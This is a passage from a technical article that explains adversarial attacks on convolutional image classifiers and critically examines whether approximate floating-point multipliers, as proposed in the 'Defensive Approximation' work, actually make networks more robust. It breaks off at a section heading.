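# Approximate computing as a defence against adversarial examples in convolutional neural networks

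## Adversarial examples, approximate multipliers and kinds of attacker

Adversarial examples are images that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Defensive approximation is meant to protect image classifiers against them by running a trained convolutional neural network on deliberately inexact multipliers. Guesmi, Baklouti and colleagues proposed it in *Defensive Approximation*, which they released in June 2020 and published at the computer architecture conference ASPLOS in April 2021. They said the network would resist attacks better, need no retraining and use less energy.

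Engineers designed such multipliers to save power, without considering security. This raises the question of whether the errors make a network harder to fool or only disrupt the attacks that researchers have used to test it.

### What the network computes

A convolutional neural network passes an image through a series of layers. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of learned numbers, called a filter, slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each number in the filter by the pixel beneath it, then adds up the products and a constant. A 5 × 5 filter on a greyscale image takes 25 multiplications per position. The sum is large where the patch of image resembles the filter, so each filter detects a pattern, such as an edge. The sums then pass through an activation function, usually ReLU, which sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Later layers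 do the same to the outputs of earlier layers.

A convolutional network can need billions of multiplications to process one image. The survey *Hardware Approximate Techniques for Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (Armeniakos, Zervakis and colleagues, 2022) lists 0.34 million multiply-and-add operations per image for LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, and 15.48 billion for VGG-16, a much larger one that classifies photographs.

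The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, per class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose a network gives an image of a 3 the logits 4.0 for "three", 2.5 for "eight" and 0 for "seven". Softmax turns these into about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, so the classifier predicts "three". The margin is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit of any other class, which is 1.5 in this example. An attacker succeeds by pushing the margin below zero.

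Guesmi and colleagues define confidence as the same difference taken after softmax, which is 0.63 in the example. Doubling all three scores would raise it to 0.90, but a network that doubled its scores on every image would still assign the same labels as before, even to adversarial images. High confidence by itself is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

### Small changes and how to measure them

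An attacker adds a change δ to an image x, whose pixels are each on a scale from 0 to 1. The image x + δ is an adversarial example if the classifier labels x correctly but x + δ wrongly, and the size of δ stays within a limit ε, the perturbation budget. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

Size needs a definition, and two are common. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance: square the changes, add them, take the root. If an attacker shifts each pixel of a four-pixel image by 0.1, the change measures 0.1 in L∞ and 0.2 in L2. Shifting one pixel by 0.2 and leaving the rest alone also measures 0.2 in L2, but now 0.2 in L∞ as well. On a digit from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels, a shift of 0.1 everywhere has an L2 norm of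 2.8. A budget therefore means nothing until one knows the norm. (A few attacks use L0, the number of pixels changed.)

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect of such small changes to the network's weighted sums. If a sum has n inputs, its weights have average magnitude m, and the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum grows by ε × m × n. With 784 pixels, an average weight magnitude of 0.05 and an ε of 0.1, it grows by almost 4, enough to overturn the margin of 1.5 above. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. On MNIST, with an ε of 0.25, changes of this kind made a simple one-layer classifier wrong on 99.9% of images and a deeper network wrong on 89.4%.

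### Five standard attacks

Some attacks try to maximise the network's error within a fixed budget. The tester then reports robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under that attack. Clean accuracy is the same measure without an attack. A minimum-distance attack instead looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the tester usually reports the size of that change. Attacks also differ in the information they need from the network. A gradient attack calculates how the network's output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, while a query attack submits images and observes the outputs.

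| Attack | Aim | What it uses | Usual norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Most damage within a budget | Gradient | L∞ |
| PGD | Most damage within a budget | Gradient | L∞ |
| DeepFool | Smallest change | Gradient | L2 |
| Carlini-Wagner | Smallest change | Gradient | L2 |
| HopSkipJump | Smallest change | Labels only | L2 or L∞ |

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. It finds the gradient of the loss, a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse, and moves every pixel by exactly ε in the direction that raises it:

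x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. After each step, it resets any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest value within that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses for each image clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. However, their networks had usable gradients, so the conjecture gives little assurance about networks without them.

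*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) builds on the linear case, where the distance to the decision boundary can be calculated exactly. If a two-class classifier has score f(x) = w·x + b and its boundary is where the score is zero, the nearest point on the boundary is at distance |f(x)| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the L2 norm of the weights. For example, if the score is 1 and the weights are (3, 4), then ‖w‖ is 5, and the shortest change that reaches the boundary is (−0.12, −0.16), which has length 0.2. Real networks are not linear, so DeepFool approximates the network as linear around the current image, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. Doubling the scores, as in the earlier example, doubles both the margin and its gradient, so the distance to the boundary does not change.

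Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set up a trade-off and let an optimiser solve it. Their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · (best logit among the other classes − logit of the target class)

and stops counting the second term once the target class is ahead. A search over the constant c finds the balance that gives the smallest successful change. The attacker can also require the target class to lead by a chosen amount. Without that requirement the attack settles just beyond the boundary, which is fine on the network under attack but fragile anywhere else: a second network whose boundary lies slightly further out will still classify the image correctly.

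HopSkipJump, introduced by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, needs only the predicted label. It starts with an image that the network already gets wrong, such as a very noisy version of the original, and searches along the line back to the original until it reaches the decision boundary. There it tries many tiny random steps and records which ones keep the wrong label. It estimates the gradient's direction by averaging the steps, with a minus sign for those that restore the right label. The attack then moves in that direction, searches back towards the original for the boundary, and repeats the process, ending closer to the original each time. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggested it as a simple first check on any new defence.

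When any of the five attacks fails to find an adversarial example, one may still exist. Carlini and Wagner point out that attacks therefore give only an upper bound on robustness, and that the bound is useless if the attack is weak. They tested their attacks on defensive distillation, a defence that retrains a network on the softened probabilities of another. It had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on every image. The choice matters even among attacks that work. On a LeNet trained on MNIST, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that FGSM needed changes about five times as large as DeepFool's, so a tester with only FGSM would have thought the network far more robust than it was.

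### Arithmetic that is wrong on purpose

Approximate computing accepts inexact results in return for lower energy use, chip area or delay. It suits programs whose final output tolerates small intermediate errors, such as image classifiers. A classifier only needs to give the correct class the highest score, so errors don't change its prediction if they shift the scores relative to each other by less than the winning margin. Errors of opposite sign also partly cancel within a long sum, and ReLU replaces negative sums with zero, which removes their error as long as the approximate sum is still negative.

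Neural networks' tolerance of approximation has limits. Armeniakos and colleagues describe one case in which approximate multipliers reduced a digit classifier's accuracy to almost 10%, about the level of random guessing, before five rounds of retraining brought it back above 90%. They also warn that complex networks can be sensitive to even slight approximation. Whether an approximate multiplier can be used without retraining therefore depends on the multiplier and the network.

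Designers target the multiplier because a neural network chip contains thousands of units that multiply and add, and in each unit the multiplier is larger and uses more energy than the adder. The Ax-FPM, the multiplier in the original proposal, saves energy by simplifying the adders inside a floating-point multiplier. The percentage saved across the whole device is smaller than the percentage saved in the multiplier. Armeniakos and colleagues cite estimates that main memory alone takes between 30% and 80% of a system's energy.

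Two averages describe a multiplier's error. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the approximate product and the exact one. The mean relative error divides each distance by the size of the exact product before averaging. For example, if a circuit returns 0.6 instead of 0.5 and 0.02 instead of 0.01, its mean absolute error is only 0.055, but its mean relative error is 60% because the smaller product is double its exact value.

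Neither average keeps the sign of the error, which can matter more than the size in a convolution. If each of the 25 products under a 5 × 5 filter is 0.1 too high, the sum is 2.5 too high, but if about half are too high and half too low, most of the error cancels out. A constant error is also easy to correct by adjusting the constant that the layer already adds. One study in the survey compared 600 approximate multipliers in neural networks and found that the variance and the root mean square of the error best predicted which would work well.

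Quantization also saves energy by giving up precision, but it does so by storing the weights or the activations (the values that pass between layers) with fewer bits and then computing correctly on the rounded numbers. For example, the exact product of 0.33 and 0.48 is 0.1584. A quantized network that keeps one decimal place rounds the inputs to 0.3 and 0.5 and multiplies them correctly to get 0.15. An approximate multiplier takes 0.33 and 0.48 in full and might return 0.19. Its error depends on the combination of the two inputs, whereas quantization rounds each number separately. Designers can combine the methods, and many run 8-bit numbers through approximate multipliers.

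Most approximate multipliers are deterministic, so the same two inputs always give the same approximate product. The approximate network is therefore a fixed function of the image, like the exact network, and has its own decision boundaries and very likely its own adversarial examples. Whether an attacker can find them depends on what the attacker knows.

### Who is attacking

Guesmi and colleagues consider an attacker who has the trained weights, perhaps because the model is public, but does not know that the device uses approximate multipliers. The attacker makes adversarial examples on a copy of the network that uses exact multipliers, then submits them to the device. This is a transfer attack, because the images are made on one network and used against another. It works only if the two networks make the same mistakes on the same images.

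An attacker without the weights can still send images to the device, collect its labels and train a substitute network to imitate it. This is again a transfer attack, now from the substitute to the device. The two networks now differ in their weights as well as their arithmetic, so the attack may fail merely because the substitute is a poor copy. The same attacker can also use HopSkipJump to attack the approximate network directly through queries, without a substitute.

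A white-box attacker has full access to the target, including its weights and its inexact arithmetic. White-box attacks are a harder test than transfer attacks, so a defence tested only against transfer attacks may look better than it is. Mądry and colleagues trained networks to resist attack, and their best one for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 64% accuracy against transfer attacks but only 46% against the strongest white-box attacks.

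An attacker who knows every detail of the approximate network may still fail with a standard gradient attack. This is called gradient masking when the arithmetic has made the gradients useless but adversarial examples still exist within the budget. An adaptive attacker designs the attack around the particular defence. Against approximate multipliers, that could mean using the approximate network for the forward pass but computing gradients from a smooth substitute, a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

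## How an approximate multiplier changes what a network computes

Guesmi and colleagues built the Ax-FPM by changing one part of an ordinary floating-point multiplier. A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, an 8-bit exponent and a mantissa, and its value is

± mantissa × 2^exponent

Nearly all numbers have a mantissa that is at least 1 and less than 2. The first binary digit of such a mantissa is always 1, so the format stores only the 23 digits that follow.

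An exact multiplier works out the sign, adds the exponents, multiplies the mantissas and rounds the result. For example, to multiply 0.75 (1.5 × 2⁻¹) by 0.625 (1.25 × 2⁻¹), it adds the exponents to get −2 and multiplies the mantissas to get 1.875, so the product is 1.875 × 2⁻², or 0.46875.

The Ax-FPM computes the sign and exponent exactly and approximates only the product of the mantissas. An exponent that is off by one doubles or halves the result, and *Defending with Errors* (Guesmi, Alouani and colleagues, 2022), a longer follow-up to the original paper, cites evidence that exponent errors can drastically reduce a network's accuracy. Processing the mantissa also accounts for about 81% of the multiplier's power consumption.

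### An array of adders

Multiplying two binary mantissas works like long multiplication on paper. With two digits after the point, 1.5 is 1.10 and 1.25 is 1.01. Without the points, these are the whole numbers 6 and 5:

```
      110      6
    × 101      5
    -----
      110      6 × 1
     000       6 × 0, one place to the left
    110        6 × 1, two places to the left
    -----
    11110      30
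```

Dividing 30 by 16 restores the binary point and gives 1.875. Each row between the lines is a partial product, either a copy of the upper number or zero.

An array multiplier carries out this sum in hardware. For two n-digit numbers, it has n² AND gates, which produce the digits of the partial products, and n − 1 rows of adders, which add each partial product to the running total. The Ax-FPM multiplies 24-digit mantissas, so an array multiplier for them has 576 AND gates and 23 rows of 24 adders.

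Each cell in a row is a full adder, a circuit that adds three bits: two digits, A and B, and a carry-in from another cell. The total ranges from 0 to 3, so it takes two bits, a sum digit and a carry-out worth twice as much. Guesmi and colleagues replaced this circuit with AMA5, an approximate adder from earlier work on low-power signal processing. AMA5 copies B to the sum and A to the carry-out without adding them, and the carry-in has no effect.

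| A | B | Carry-in | Exact carry-out, sum | AMA5 carry-out, sum | Error in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |

The error in the last column equals A minus the carry-in, because AMA5 gives 2A + B and the correct value is A + B + carry-in. The error is zero when A and the carry-in are equal and plus or minus one when they differ, so AMA5 is wrong in four of the eight rows.

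Masadeh, Hasan and Tahar (2018) give the same truth table in *Comparative Study of Approximate Multipliers*. They built AMA5 from two buffers, circuits that pass a signal on at full strength. This version uses 8 transistors, compared with 28 for the exact adder. They considered it unrealistic to treat AMA5 as two bare wires that take up no area, as other designers had, because its outputs have to drive further circuits.

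### Why the products come out too large

The error of AMA5 averages zero if all eight input combinations are equally common. But the Ax-FPM's errors are overwhelmingly in one direction, so the bias must come from how the array connects the AMA5 cells and from the digits that reach them.

The small multiplication above shows how much the connections matter. If each cell in a row passes its carry to the cell on its left, every carry is lost except the one from the leftmost cell, because AMA5 ignores its carry-in. The designer must still choose which number enters at A and which at B.

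Whether the same six cells give a result that is too high or too low depends on their wiring. If the partial product enters at A and the running total at B, the row adds only a leftmost carry to the total, worth 8 on that row's scale, when it should add 6. The result is 38 instead of 30, so 0.75 × 0.625 comes out as 0.594, which is 27% too high. With A and B swapped, the row discards most of the running total. The result is 24, so the product comes out as 0.375, which is 20% too low.

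The arrangement that errs upwards does so because of the leading 1 of the mantissa, which produces the leftmost carry whenever a row has something to add. That carry is worth 8, which is more than any three-digit binary number. Full-size mantissas behave the same way. Such a circuit would overestimate every product, by 39% on average if the mantissas are spread evenly between 1 and 2. The Ax-FPM behaves similarly but cannot match this arrangement exactly, since Guesmi and colleagues report a mean relative error of 33% and a few products that are too small.

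Error figures for whole-number multipliers don't carry over directly to mantissas. When Masadeh and colleagues used AMA5 throughout an 8 × 8 array, 99% of products were wrong and the mean relative error was 68%. That mean covers all whole numbers from 0 to 255, whereas an 8-digit mantissa always falls in the upper half of that range. Restricting AMA5 to the cells behind the lower half of the result reduced the mean relative error to 3%. Designers commonly restrict approximation in this way to protect the most significant digits, but Guesmi and colleagues used AMA5 throughout because they wanted errors large enough to affect the network.

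### The measured errors

Guesmi and colleagues multiplied 100 million random pairs of numbers between −1 and 1, the range of most values inside a convolutional network, and compared the results with exact products. In 96% of cases the approximate product was larger in magnitude. The mantissa array does not process the sign, so positive products were usually too high and negative ones too low.

The errors also tended to grow with the numbers being multiplied. They could jump after a tiny change in one operand, because the change can flip a binary digit that the circuit then puts in the wrong place. The 2022 follow-up found the same patterns in a smaller version of the multiplier for bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the same exponent range as 32-bit floating point but a shorter mantissa.

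An approximate multiplier's error depends on its inputs, so an average can hide large errors. In *Error Analysis of Approximate Array Multipliers*, Masadeh, Hasan and Tahar (2019) tested 20 approximate 8-bit designs on every possible pair of inputs. One design, which used an approximate adder other than AMA5 in the lowest seven digits of the result, had an average error of 102, but individual errors ranged from 0 to 518. With AMA5 in the same position, the average error was 44, but when they divided the inputs into 256 blocks, five blocks still fell below their threshold for acceptable image quality.

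Other approximate multipliers produce different patterns of error. Guesmi and colleagues compared the Ax-FPM with HEAP, a floating-point multiplier that some of them had designed earlier from a mixture of approximate adders. HEAP's mean relative error was 12%, its errors depended less on the inputs than the Ax-FPM's did, and its results exceeded the exact ones in only 34% of cases.

### From one product to a whole layer

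An error that is a fixed share of each product has a simple effect on a convolution. If every product w × x becomes (1 + e) × w × x, then the whole sum s becomes

s′ = (1 + e) × s

Kim, Del Barrio and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Effects of Approximate Multiplication on Convolutional Neural Networks* that this is roughly what happens even when individual errors vary. A convolution adds many products, so the variations tend to average out and leave only the mean error e. Their argument requires the multiplier to treat positive and negative products alike, as the Ax-FPM does. It also requires errors to be spread evenly over the range of inputs, which is less certain for the Ax-FPM.

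Such scaling does little harm because a network depends on how values compare with each other. A filter finds an edge where its output is higher than elsewhere, and the classifier picks the highest logit. Kim and colleagues therefore consider it more important for errors to affect all outputs equally than for them to be small on average. One multiplier they tested, Mitch-w6, makes products 5.9% too small on average. When the large image classifiers ResNet and Inception-v4 used it without retraining, the share of images whose true class was missing from the top five predictions stayed within 0.2% of the figure for exact multiplication.

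Scaling may also explain a convolution test in which Guesmi and colleagues applied one filter to six images of increasing similarity to it. With the Ax-FPM, the output was higher than the exact one for similar images and lower for dissimilar ones, and the gap widened with similarity. They concluded that the approximation highlights important features, but a constant factor would produce the same pattern, provided the dissimilar images had negative sums. If e is one third, for example, a sum of 3 becomes 4, 6 becomes 8, and −3 becomes −4. To show that the multiplier favours matching features, the ratio of approximate to exact output, and not only the difference, would have to rise with similarity.

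The averaging works less well in sums with few terms. For products of similar size and the same sign, the random part of the relative error shrinks by the square root of their number, so it is 5 times smaller in a sum of 25 products and 24 times smaller in a sum of 576. Kim and colleagues therefore expect trouble with depthwise convolutions, which handle each input channel separately and so add fewer products. They also expect more uneven errors in a network's early layers but consider them tolerable there. That looks too optimistic for the Ax-FPM's design, since Guesmi and colleagues found in 2022 that approximating the first convolutional layer reduced accuracy the most in their two deeper networks.

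### Bias, variance and depth

Alahakoon, Saadat and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Multiplier Induced Error Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, used a different model, in which the multiplier adds an error to each product instead of scaling it. If the errors have mean μ and variance σ² and are uncorrelated with each other, the expected squared error of a sum of m products is

mσ² + m²μ²

The variance term grows in proportion to m and the bias term in proportion to m². In a sum of m = 25 products, with μ and σ both equal to 0.1, variance contributes 0.25 and bias contributes 6.25. Bias dominates whenever |μ| is well above σ/√m. Since sums in modern networks have hundreds of terms or more, Alahakoon and colleagues conclude that bias does more harm than variance.

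They tested the formula by adding random errors to every multiplication in three sizes of ResNet. As they raised μ and σ, the share of images with the true class among the top five guesses fell from the high 80s to below 10%, and the deepest network deteriorated soonest. The sum of the predicted squared errors over all layers correlated strongly with accuracy (rank correlation −0.86). ReLU does not amplify these errors, because its outputs never differ by more than its inputs do.

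The hardware experiment supports the formula better than it supports the conclusion about bias. It used an image classifier on a programmable chip whose multiplier had an adjustable correction term, and accuracy ranged from 72.4% to 77.5% over twelve settings. The best result came at the smallest σ, 0.0161, with a bias of 0.000012. A setting with almost no bias but a σ of 0.0184 reached only 75.8%. In a sum of 576 products, the bias at the best setting would have had to be more than 50 times larger to match the effect of the variance, so the loss of accuracy in this experiment came from the variance.

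The Ax-FPM's bias is mostly proportional rather than additive. It makes nearly every product too large in magnitude, so its errors on positive and negative products have opposite signs and their plain average can be close to zero. The type of bias matters because adding 0.1 to every product raises all the outputs of a filter by the same amount and can push negative sums above zero, where ReLU no longer removes them. Enlarging every product by a third leaves each sum's sign and the order of the outputs unchanged. By Alahakoon and colleagues' formula, this enlargement is a large distortion, even though a network may make the same decisions afterwards.

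Proportional errors compound from layer to layer. ReLU and max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small region) preserve a positive scale factor, so two convolutional layers that each enlarge their sums by 30% together enlarge the values by 69%. The constants that each layer adds (biases) do not grow with the sums, so the effect is not exactly a simple rescaling, and the balance between classes can shift. Many networks use batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales a layer's outputs using stored statistics. Kim and colleagues found that it can stop errors from building up if its parameters are adjusted for the approximate arithmetic.

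### The same image always gets the same errors

Like most approximate multipliers, the Ax-FPM is deterministic, so its errors are not random, though they are hard to predict by hand. Guesmi and colleagues describe these errors as noise and call them unpredictable. The 2022 follow-up acknowledges that the multiplier is deterministic and concludes that an attacker could adapt by finding a function that models the approximate network's gradient.

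White-box attacks found adversarial examples on the Ax-FPM network, but Guesmi and colleagues report that these needed larger changes to the input than on the exact network.

The Ax-FPM's lack of randomness weakens two of their comparisons. They criticize quantization for producing a deterministic network, which attackers can reverse-engineer, but the same is true of the Ax-FPM. They also support their findings with a mathematical argument based on work by Lecuyer and colleagues, who add random noise to a network and estimate its average output over many runs. That work's guarantee depends on the randomness. Repeated runs of an Ax-FPM network on the same image would give the same output, so averaging them would achieve nothing.

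### Three explanations for a gain in robustness

Guesmi and colleagues suggest that an approximate multiplier's errors might protect a network by strengthening the features it detects, moving its decision boundary, or depriving the attacker of useful gradients. More than one of these effects may occur, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Attack made on the exact network | Gradient attack on the approximate network | Query attack on the approximate network |
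|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger features | Needs a larger change | Needs a larger change | Needs a larger change |
| Displaced boundary | Often fails if it stops just past the exact boundary | Succeeds with a change of about the usual size | Succeeds with a change of about the usual size |
| Useless gradients | Unaffected | Fails, or needs a much larger change | Succeeds with a change of about the usual size |

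Only stronger feature detection would make the network harder for every attacker to fool. The argument is that the Ax-FPM's errors are largest where the input matches the filter, so the network detects features more strongly and becomes more confident. An attacker would then have to alter the image more to change the network's classification.

The main evidence is an experiment on 1,000 MNIST digits, 100 from each class. Guesmi and colleagues measured confidence as the margin taken after softmax, and found that it was above 0.8 for fewer than 20% of images in the exact network and for 74.5% in the approximate network.

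However, confidence can rise without any gain in robustness. Multiplying all the logits by the same factor greater than one raises confidence but does not change any predicted label or any input's distance to the decision boundary.

The scaling expected from the Ax-FPM could explain much of the measured increase. If two convolutional layers each enlarged their sums by 30%, and the constants made little difference, the logits would grow by a factor of about 1.7. With only two classes in contention, an image with a confidence of 0.57 in the exact network would then reach 0.8.

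The 2022 follow-up also reports that, for five images of one class, the approximate network gave higher pre-softmax scores (logits) to the most relevant classes and lower ones to the less relevant classes. This does not show that the network is more robust, because scaling up all the logits would also raise the positive ones and lower the negative ones. For robustness to improve, the margin would have to grow by more than the network's sensitivity to changes in the image.

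In heat maps of the last convolutional layer, HEAP lowered the scores of important features, whereas the Ax-FPM raised them. HEAP still stopped most of the attacks generated on the exact network, so something other than stronger features must be able to block transfer attacks.

Multiplier errors in either direction could make an attack fail by displacing the decision boundary. In comparing the Ax-FPM with quantization, Guesmi and colleagues suggest that its input-dependent errors make the boundary "randomly different from the initial model". Suppose an image lies at distance 1.00 from the exact network's boundary and, in the same direction, at distance 1.05 from the approximate network's. A minimum-distance attack on the exact network might stop at 1.01 and fail on the approximate one. The approximate network is not usefully safer, since a change of 1.06 would fool it. An attack that continued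 until the wrong class led the true class by several points would probably cross both boundaries.

Displacing the decision boundary should also make attacks built on the approximate network often fail on the exact one, and for some images the approximate boundary should be closer than the exact boundary. If it were closer as often as it was further away, about half of the adversarial images that stopped at the exact boundary would still fool the approximate network. A much lower success rate would suggest that the approximate arithmetic had weakened the effect of the attacker's small changes.

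Guesmi and colleagues report in the follow-up that gradients with respect to the image shrink almost to zero when several layers are approximate. This can hinder only an attacker who works on the approximate network itself. It cannot explain why attacks made on the exact network fail against the approximate one, because the attacker computes those gradients with exact multiplication.

The small array multiplier shows how inexact arithmetic can have this effect. With the partial product entering at A, the row adds 8 whether the mantissa is 1.25, 1.5 or 1.75. As the number increases, the product barely changes until the number reaches the next power of two, where the product doubles. If the number is a pixel value, the output is a staircase whose gradient is close to zero on each step and undefined at the jumps. FGSM or PGD could then find no direction to follow, even if a modest change to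 several pixels would flip the label. HopSkipJump, which needs only labels, could still find that change.

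## The first experiments: attacks made on the exact network

In their 2021 paper, Guesmi and colleagues first tested defensive approximation against an attacker who has the trained weights but runs them with exact multiplication. They used LeNet-5, which has two convolutional layers, to classify MNIST digits, and AlexNet, which has five, to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Because they had no chip with the Ax-FPM, they emulated the multiplier in software. They used it only in the convolutional layers and kept exact multiplication in the final layers. Each approximate network had the same weights as its exact counterpart.

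The first experiments used eight attacks to make adversarial images on the exact network, then tested those images on the approximate network. Five were FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump. Of the other three, JSMA uses gradients to choose a few pixels and changes them heavily. The local search attack also looks for a few influential pixels, but relies on the class scores. The boundary attack, a forerunner of HopSkipJump, needs only the predicted labels.

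Every attack on the exact networks succeeded on every image. The table gives the success rates against the approximate networks. In the last column, the attacker had no access to the weights and used a substitute network.

| Attack | LeNet-5, same weights | AlexNet, same weights | LeNet-5, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12% | 38% | 22% |
| PGD | 28% | 31% | 0% |
| JSMA | 9% | 32% | 13% |
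| Carlini-Wagner | 1% | 17% | 0% |
| DeepFool | 17% | 35% | 25% |
| Local search | 18% | 36% | 26% |
| Boundary attack | 17% | 37% | 27% |
| HopSkipJump | 2% | 12% | 0% |

With the same weights, the attacks' average success rate fell from 100% to 13% on LeNet-5 and to 30% on AlexNet. These averages make the defence look slightly better than it is, because an attacker can try several attacks on the same image. Trying all eight would fool the approximate LeNet-5 on at least 28% of images and the approximate AlexNet on at least 38%. The true figures depend on how much the attacks overlap in the images they fool, which Guesmi and colleagues do not report.

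### The substitute-network test

In Guesmi and colleagues' results, five of the eight attacks succeeded more often when the adversarial images were made on a substitute trained on the approximate network's labels than when they were made on the true weights. The average success rate was also slightly higher with the substitute, at 14%. These results contradict the claim they make in their abstract that adversarial images transfer even less well from the substitute.

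An attacker who has to reconstruct the network should do worse than one who has its weights. It is also odd that PGD fell from 28% to 0% while FGSM, a single step of the same method, rose from 12% to 22%. The multiplier is the same in both tests, so the substitute or the attack settings probably caused the difference. Guesmi and colleagues do not describe the substitute's architecture, its accuracy or the number of queries used to build it.

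They ran the same kind of attack against an exact LeNet-5, and all eight methods succeeded every time. That is surprising too, because a substitute has different weights from its target, and minimum-distance attacks seldom transfer perfectly between such networks. One possible explanation is that they counted only images that had already fooled the exact network. In that case the 100% success rate would follow from how they selected the images, and the comparison would overstate the benefit of the approximate multiplier.

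### What the tests leave out

HopSkipJump and the boundary attack need only a network's predicted labels, so an attacker could run them directly on the approximate network. Guesmi and colleagues report no such test. They made the images for both attacks on the exact network or on a substitute, so the 2% for HopSkipJump measures how well its images transfer to the approximate network, not how well the attack works when run on that network directly.

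Slow emulation may be the reason, but by 2022 Guesmi and colleagues had used several processor cores to cut the time for one run of an approximate 16-bit LeNet-5 from 57 seconds to 9. A thousand queries would then take two and a half hours, so they could have tested at least a few digits.

The 2021 paper also doesn't give the perturbation budget for FGSM or PGD, the number of PGD steps or the number of images. The 2022 paper reprints the transfer results without adding these details. Without them, a success rate of 28% is hard to interpret, because a PGD attack on MNIST is a weak test with a budget of 0.05 and a strong one with a budget of 0.3.

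FGSM's perfect score on the exact network is a clue to how Guesmi and colleagues ran the attack. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues' deeper MNIST network still classified about one image in ten correctly. Carlini and Wagner reached 100% with FGSM on MNIST when they let it aim for the easiest wrong class, but they searched for the smallest budget that worked on each image. Guesmi and colleagues may have searched in the same way, which would make their FGSM in effect a minimum-distance attack. Or they may have used a very large budget, or left out the images on which FGSM failed.

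The same doubt applies to PGD. Some versions stop as soon as the label changes, while others use all their steps and push the image deeper into the wrong class. For their later experiments with a 16-bit multiplier, Guesmi and colleagues ran PGD for all 40 steps to get a stronger attack. They do not say whether they did so for the transfer tests.

### Why images just past the boundary are fragile

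Suppose a minimum-distance attack, which stops just past the decision boundary, leaves the exact network with a score of 5.00 for the true class and 5.02 for a wrong one. If the approximate multiplier shifts the difference by 0.1 in favour of the true class, the true class wins by 0.08 and the attack fails. If the attacker had continued until the wrong class led by 3, the same shift would have reduced that lead only to 2.9.

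Shifts in random directions would still leave about half of these images misclassified. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded only 1% of the time on LeNet-5, so there must be another cause as well.

A further reason is that the attacker chooses the change to suit one particular network. In the earlier DeepFool example, the shortest change that took a linear classifier with weights (3, 4) from a score of 1 to its boundary was (−0.12, −0.16), which has length 0.2. Now take a second classifier with weights (4, 3) that also gives the image a score of 1. The same change lowers its score by only

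4 × 0.12 + 3 × 0.16 = 0.96

so the second classifier still gives the right label, with a score of 0.04. It is no more robust than the first, because the change (−0.16, −0.12) also has length 0.2 and takes its score to zero. An attacker who knew nothing about the second classifier could defeat it by making the original change 5% longer.

A minimum-distance attack made on one network can therefore fail almost every time on another that is just as easy to fool. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) gives a proof that transfer depends only on where the adversarial image lies relative to the two networks' boundaries. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured these boundaries in pairs of models and found that they were closer to each other than to the original image. An attack that goes some way past the first boundary will therefore often cross the second.

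Experiments with ordinary networks gave similar results. In tests for *TREND* (2020), PGD images transferred more readily than images from DeepFool, or from the Carlini-Wagner attack when the wrong class did not have to lead by a set margin. Requiring a larger lead made the Carlini-Wagner images transfer better but also changed the images more. The researchers advised against using DeepFool for transfer attacks.

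Carlini and Wagner call the required lead κ. They trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, and attacked one with images made on the other. The success rate rose steadily as they increased κ from 0, and reached nearly 100% at a κ of 20. Against a network protected by defensive distillation, it reached 100% at a κ of 40. They therefore recommended that anyone who proposes a defence make high-confidence adversarial images on an unprotected network and show that these fail on the protected one. Guesmi and colleagues cite this work but report no such test and do not state the κ they used.

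Their results only partly fit this account. Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump, which both search extensively for a small change, had the two lowest success rates on each network. But DeepFool and the boundary attack are also designed to find small changes, and on LeNet-5 they transferred more often than FGSM.

Very small errors don't necessarily undo such an attack. Guesmi and colleagues tried the CIFAR-10 images on a network that used exact multiplication in bfloat16, whose rounding errors are orders of magnitude smaller than the Ax-FPM's errors. The FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner images still succeeded 100% of the time. The attacks must have pushed the images far enough past the boundary to survive rounding, though often not far enough to survive the Ax-FPM.

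### Attacks that aim for a larger lead

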